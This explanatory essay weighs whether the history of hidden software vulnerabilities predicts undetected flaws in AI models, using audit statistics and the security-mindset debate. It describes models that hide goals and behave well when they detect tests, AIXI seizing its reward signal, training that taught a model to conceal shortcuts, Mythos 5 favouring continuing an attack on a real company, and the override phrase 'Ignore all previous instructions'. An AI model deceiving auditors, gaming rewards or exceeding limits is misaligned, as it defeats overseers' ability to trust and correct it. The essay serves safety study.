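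Replacing a model can remove a flaw or pass it on. GPT-3 inherited its anomalous tokens from GPT-2 because it used the same vocabulary. GPT-4 had trouble with " davidjl", another token that seems to come from a Reddit user's name, and turned it into strings such as "jndl". The programmer Simon Willison presumes that this token also dates back to GPT-2. Less visible traits could spread through training data, since Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models.

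A flaw can also fade without anyone trying to fix it. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, and its newest models show less of it mainly as a side effect of other changes to training. Such improvements do not always last. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 on the same ten-point scale, but the later Mythos 5 averaged about 4.

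## Whether the software record predicts undetected flaws in AI

Nobody has measured how long flaws go undetected in AI models, so people have looked to software to judge how many remain. Some researchers think the history of software is a strong reason to distrust a model in which nobody has found a serious flaw. Others think the comparison is misleading because training a model is nothing like defending a computer against intruders. The software record supports expecting undetected flaws in AI models, but it is a much poorer guide to whether any of them would be catastrophic.

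### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Critical flaws stayed hidden for years in code that many people had examined.
2. AI models are harder to read than code, so their flaws should be at least as hard to find.
3. An attacker, or a capable AI system pursuing a goal, will search out the rare situations in which a safeguard fails.
4. After the first critical try, nobody will be able to repair a flaw.
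5. The absence of known flaws in a model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

The premises about examined code and readability concern how likely people are to miss a flaw, while those about searching and repair concern how much harm a missed flaw would do. A critic can therefore accept that models contain many undetected flaws and still doubt that any of them will lead to disaster.

How weak the evidence is depends on how often an audit would find a flaw that was there. Suppose you start by thinking that a model has an even chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If an audit detects a share d of such flaws and never accuses a sound model, the chance that a model has a flaw after passing is (1 − d)/(2 − d):

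| Share of flaws the audit detects | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 51% | 33% |
| 22% | 44% |

The two lowest detection rates are roughly those of the automated auditor in *AuditBench* on models that were easier and harder to audit. At a detection rate of 22%, an audit that finds nothing barely lowers the probability that a model has a hidden flaw.

The probability you assign before an audit matters just as much. Nearly every large program that people have searched hard turned out to contain vulnerabilities. If you start out 99% sure that a program has one, and an audit that would detect it 90% of the time finds nothing, you would still be 91% sure. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the starting probability of a catastrophic flaw in a model should be near 99%, as it is for a vulnerability in a large program, or far lower.

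### Security mindset

The argument's best-known supporters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) compared AI safety with computer security because both need systems that withstand "intelligent searches for loopholes". He imagined a program with a dozen vulnerabilities, none of which causes trouble in ordinary use. An attacker who finds all twelve may be able to chain them together to break in.

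Soares argued that a system searching a vast number of possible plans for the highest-scoring one will often choose something extreme, and that a designer's assumptions are most likely to fail in extreme situations. The argument did not assume that an AI system would attack anyone.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, argues that the inputs that make a program misbehave may be so rare that random testing would not find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might still work one out.

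The dialogue then describes ordinary paranoia as imagining attacks and blocking each one, for instance by hiding the file that holds users' passwords. Security mindset, a term Yudkowsky takes from Schneier, also tries to remove assumptions that might be false, such as the assumption that the file will stay hidden. A designer with this mindset has the computer store only a hash of each password, which it can use to check a login but cannot turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in.

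Yudkowsky therefore mainly advises designing systems that stay safe even if one of the designer's beliefs about them is wrong, because he doubts that anyone can find every flaw by looking. He praises OpenBSD's developers for treating any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. But OpenBSD contained a remote crash bug that went unreported for 27 years, so even this attitude leaves some flaws hidden.

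Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a longer statement of Yudkowsky's view, gives an example of a loophole that involves no malice. AIXI is a theoretical design for an AI that chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined people controlling the signal to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because maximising the signal is all that AIXI does.

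In *Security Mindset*, elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, describes being hired every year to test one organisation's website and finding the same flaw each time. The developers kept adding filters against the latest attack instead of correcting how the site handled text, so a slightly different attack always worked. Elspood thinks few, if any, non-trivial programs could survive a year with a million-dollar reward for finding a flaw.

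Elspood also reports that for about 80% of the kinds of vulnerability found in web applications, there was a practical way to stop developers from introducing them at all. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications once developers no longer managed memory directly. Elspood doubts that AI researchers would accept similar restrictions on their work.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use computer security as one of three models for the problem, alongside space probes and nuclear reactors. According to Kraus's summary in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they argue that security measures must hold up in every strange case that an intelligent opponent might exploit, and that a superhuman AI could itself be that opponent.

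*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a more moderate version. It compares the safety training of chatbots with security features added to a finished system, which tend to leave gaps. It also reports that professional software typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 6,000 to 20,000 bugs in a program of 400,000 lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on a program of that size and gets the rate down to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in all. The rate of hidden flaws therefore varies between programs, and a developer who spends enough can remove nearly all of them. But NASA's programmers knew what their program was supposed to do and could read every line.

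### Whether training resembles an opponent

Some alignment researchers reject the comparison because they think security is an unusual field. Most engineers never face an opponent who adapts to their work, and most people find the security mindset unnatural, which suggests that few other problems reward it. These critics also point out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a program. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or combine separate training runs by adding up their weight changes. Swapping two steps of an encryption method usually makes it useless or insecure.

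A system that tolerates random changes may still fail on inputs chosen by an attacker. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence for image-classifying AI models, published at a top security conference. An attacker normally alters an image in small steps, in the direction that increases the model's error. With this defence, moving in that direction made the model more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary images to 5% under attack. The Go program KataGo was similarly strong in normal play but weak against a strategy chosen to beat it.

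Critics reply that a system can be vulnerable to chosen inputs and still have good values. A decent person might do terrible things under torture, but tries to avoid being tortured. A model with good values would likewise try to avoid inputs that make it misbehave. This is a reasonable standard, and some current models may not meet it. During Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 found evidence that it was attacking a real company and interpreted it in ways that favoured continuing.

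A more fundamental objection is that training, unlike an attacker, does not try to get around defences. Attackers learn to avoid a security measure, so one that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. A training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time does not face an opponent that adapts to it. Users do search for ways round a chatbot's safeguards, but the chatbot does not steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points.

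Defenders of the comparison accept that training is not an opponent, but they argue that training searches through possible models for one that scores well, and the model it finds might be an opponent. They conclude that developers need a security mindset when they choose what to reward.

Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning during training, which led the model to mention its shortcuts less often. Training favoured whatever escaped the penalty, which shows that it can defeat a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. The critics are right about safeguards that have no influence on training, since nothing pushes the model to evade them. But when a safeguard's verdicts affect training, even indirectly, the comparison with an adapting attacker becomes much closer.

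A commenter on Arbital's article raises a narrower objection by distinguishing two problems. A developer might ask for the wrong thing and get it, as with AIXI, or ask for one thing and get a system that pursues another. The commenter thinks the article defends the comparison with security for the first problem but only asserts it for the second. Yudkowsky answers that ordinary training produces mismatched goals by default, and that an advanced system with such a goal might pretend to have the intended one.

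His answer explains why a deceptive system would be hard to detect, but it does not show that training will produce one. The premise about searching is well supported for outside attackers, because people attack AI models every day, but it remains a conjecture for the model itself. The history of software cannot confirm that conjecture, because programs have no goals of their own.

### Whether the record exaggerates the danger

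Another objection is that software with hidden flaws has mostly served people well. Developers fixed Heartbleed and Log4Shell, and the internet kept working. *Security Mindset* gives the example of TJX, a retailer whose share price soon recovered after it suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky agrees that fixing bugs as they appear is often the right policy, because it is probably a better use of limited resources when a failure would destroy nothing important. He objects to the same policy where one failure could be fatal. The good record of flawed software is therefore a reason not to expect disaster from any particular flaw, but only if people could recover from the resulting failure.

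Critics also say that people notice security failures and forget the successes. This is a fair complaint about famous cases such as Heartbleed, but it applies less to the studies that measured the lifetimes of thousands of ordinary vulnerabilities.

In the discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a commenter adds that security professionals give credit for a possible failure only when somebody can demonstrate it. That rule saves time for maintainers such as those of curl and PHP, who receive many invalid reports. But it can also delay necessary repairs, and it contributed to the delay in fixing PHP's memory weakness. Fully demonstrating a catastrophic flaw in an AI system might cause the catastrophe itself.

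### What the first critical try adds

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Soares explains the idea by comparison with a distant space probe. Engineers can update the probe's software only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates all work. If one of these fails, they cannot correct anything. An AI system that could prevent people from changing it would be in a similar position.

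Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* disagree about how much this proves. One commenter collects earlier replies to Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano accepted that there is a first critical try but expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments before it. Sam Marks thought that models might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. Joe Carlsmith argued that people can still learn from failures that do not end in disaster.

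Yudkowsky's defenders say he never denied any of this. He wrote in his 2022 list that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. They argue that the question is whether people will learn enough.

A calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a powerful system would have ten fatal flaws if nobody removed them, and work on weaker systems gives developers a 90% chance of catching each one. They would catch nine on average, so they would have learned a great deal, but their chance of catching all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they caught each flaw 99% of the time, their chance of catching all ten would be about 90%. Nobody knows whether the real number of such flaws is ten, one or none.

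How much people can learn in advance about a powerful AI system depends on how much it differs from its predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp difference between systems that are safe to study and systems that could defeat everyone. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of systems may be a good guide to the next.

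Having only one attempt does not make failure likely, either. A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* points out that each side in a war usually gets only one chance, yet one side often wins. A hidden flaw is therefore more harmful on the first critical try, but no more likely to exist. Someone who expects few serious flaws can accept that there is only one attempt and remain optimistic.

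### Reading a model and confirming a flaw

Several differences between code and models affect how well the software record predicts undetected flaws in AI. The most obvious is that people can read code but can learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights. This is a reason to expect more undetected flaws in models, but it is easy to exaggerate, because hardly anyone read the relevant lines of OpenSSL and Log4j with security in mind during the years they were readable. Readable code became a much bigger advantage in 2026, when AI systems could work through a whole program cheaply.

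Nobody knows how much auditors gain from looking inside a model. Anthropic's auditing game could not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. A better experiment would give some teams only the weights, some only the data and some neither, and would use flaws that developed throughout training. If teams with only the weights succeeded about as often as good code auditors do, the difficulty of reading models would no longer be a reason to be more pessimistic about finding flaws in AI than in software.

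A stronger reason to expect undetected flaws in AI is that auditors have no reliable way to confirm that a model has a hidden objective. In software, by contrast, outside firms confirmed 94% of the AI-reported vulnerabilities they reviewed.

A reliable test for hidden objectives would remove much of this difference. To be convincing, it would have to correctly classify many models its designers had never seen, including honest models with odd habits and dishonest ones trained to defeat it. Dishonesty probes have not met that standard, because harmless quirks also trigger them.

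### Flaws that show themselves and flaws that hide

Vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel lasted longer than other bugs, probably because ordinary use is less likely to expose them. If an AI model had a bad goal that affected many of its conversations, the flaw would resemble an ordinary bug, and millions of users would soon notice something strange. The record of vulnerabilities is therefore too pessimistic a guide to flaws of this kind.

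The record of long-undiscovered software vulnerabilities is a better guide to AI flaws that appear only in unusual situations, like the recklessness Mythos 5 showed in some hacking exercises, than to flaws that appear in ordinary use. Developers could learn which kind is more typical by checking how many of the serious flaws found after release had already appeared in records of ordinary use. If most had, ordinary bugs would be the right comparison.

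A model that can hide what it does is much harder to audit than software, because when it passes a test, its developers have to ask whether it is safe or just good at hiding its behavior. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who hid his doping for years.

Some malicious software behaves differently when someone is examining it. Analysts often run suspicious programs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can pause and inspect. Williams-King and colleagues describe malware that looks for signs of such a machine, such as a small hard drive or an unusual amount of memory, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. They suggest that an AI model could look for similar clues that it is being tested, such as whether it can reach news websites.

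Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, is the closest software counterpart to a deceptive model. Tan spent two years gaining trust and changed the hidden code when tests began to expose it. If a model did the same, the lifetimes of accidental flaws would greatly underestimate how long its deception might last. But a person chose to plant the backdoor, so the case isn't evidence that training produces deceptive models.

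Evidence on that question has to come from models that nobody trained to deceive. The argument would be much stronger if auditors found a model that had developed a hidden goal during normal training, behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and acted on the goal elsewhere. Not finding one would be less informative, because a model that hid its goal successfully would produce the same result.

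### Unlimited tests and AI auditors

Developers can study a model in ways that nobody could study Tan, which should make flaws easier to find. They can copy the model, put it in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail, and compare the results. They can also erase its memory of an earlier test, examine its internal activity, or train a copy to see how it changes.

Even a carefully deceptive AI system would have trouble passing enough varied tests. Suppose it mistakes a test for real use once in 10,000 tests, and misbehaves each time. In 100,000 tests it would misbehave about ten times on average, and the chance that it never did would be less than one in 20,000. The auditors would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

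This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If every test contains the same giveaway, such as an obviously fictional company, the model may recognise all 100,000 as tests. Researchers could check for this by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on closely matched tasks in real use. If the behaviour consistently matched, large numbers of tests would be much more reassuring.

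Attackers can run many tests too, especially on a model whose weights anyone can download. Williams-King and colleagues think attackers currently have the advantage because finding a new way to break a chatbot's safeguards takes far less effort than building a good defence. Unlimited testing therefore helps developers most with flaws they can look for privately before release.

AI auditors are another reason for some optimism. In software, a better searcher found flaws within months that people had missed for decades. If AI auditing improves in the same way, it will find more flaws than the record of human auditors suggests. But AI auditors may share blind spots with the models they examine, as separately trained Go programs shared a weakness. New models may also get better at hiding flaws as fast as auditors get better at finding them.

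According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help people see problems inside a model, but argue that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They also think that any AI able to solve the whole problem alone would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to contribute useful ideas and still safe enough to use. The code searches of 2026 modestly support his view, because models found thousands of real flaws and people could check the results. But proposals for controlling a superhuman system would be much harder to check.

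Researchers could measure whether auditing is keeping pace with hiding by using each new generation of models as both auditors and targets in the same games. They could also keep old models and audit them again with new tools, as the 2026 searches did with old code. Finding serious flaws in models that had passed earlier audits would directly support the argument and provide the first good figures for detection latency in AI. Repeated clean results would weaken the argument, at least for models of similar ability.

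### Repair after discovery

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once, which Log4j's developers could not do with their software. In this respect, AI companies are better placed than most software maintainers to limit the harm from a flaw found late, but they lose this advantage once people have downloaded a model's weights.

Repairs are usually less reliable in a model than in software, as KataGo's developer found. Williams-King and colleagues report that for 22 months, users could get past the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". The flaw was publicly known for most of that time, so the difficulty was in fixing it. Elspood's client made the same mistake with its filters, which blocked known attacks but left the cause in place.

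Developers can therefore repair a model less completely than the software record suggests, although they can distribute the repair quickly. A convincing counterexample would be a repair that still worked after skilled attackers had studied it and trained new attacks against it.

Developers may also know about a flaw and decide not to fix it. A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says that at least two people had worked out how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode and described it in classified reports. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive and told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control room did not display the number operators needed to avoid them. If that account is right, more auditing would not have prevented the accident.
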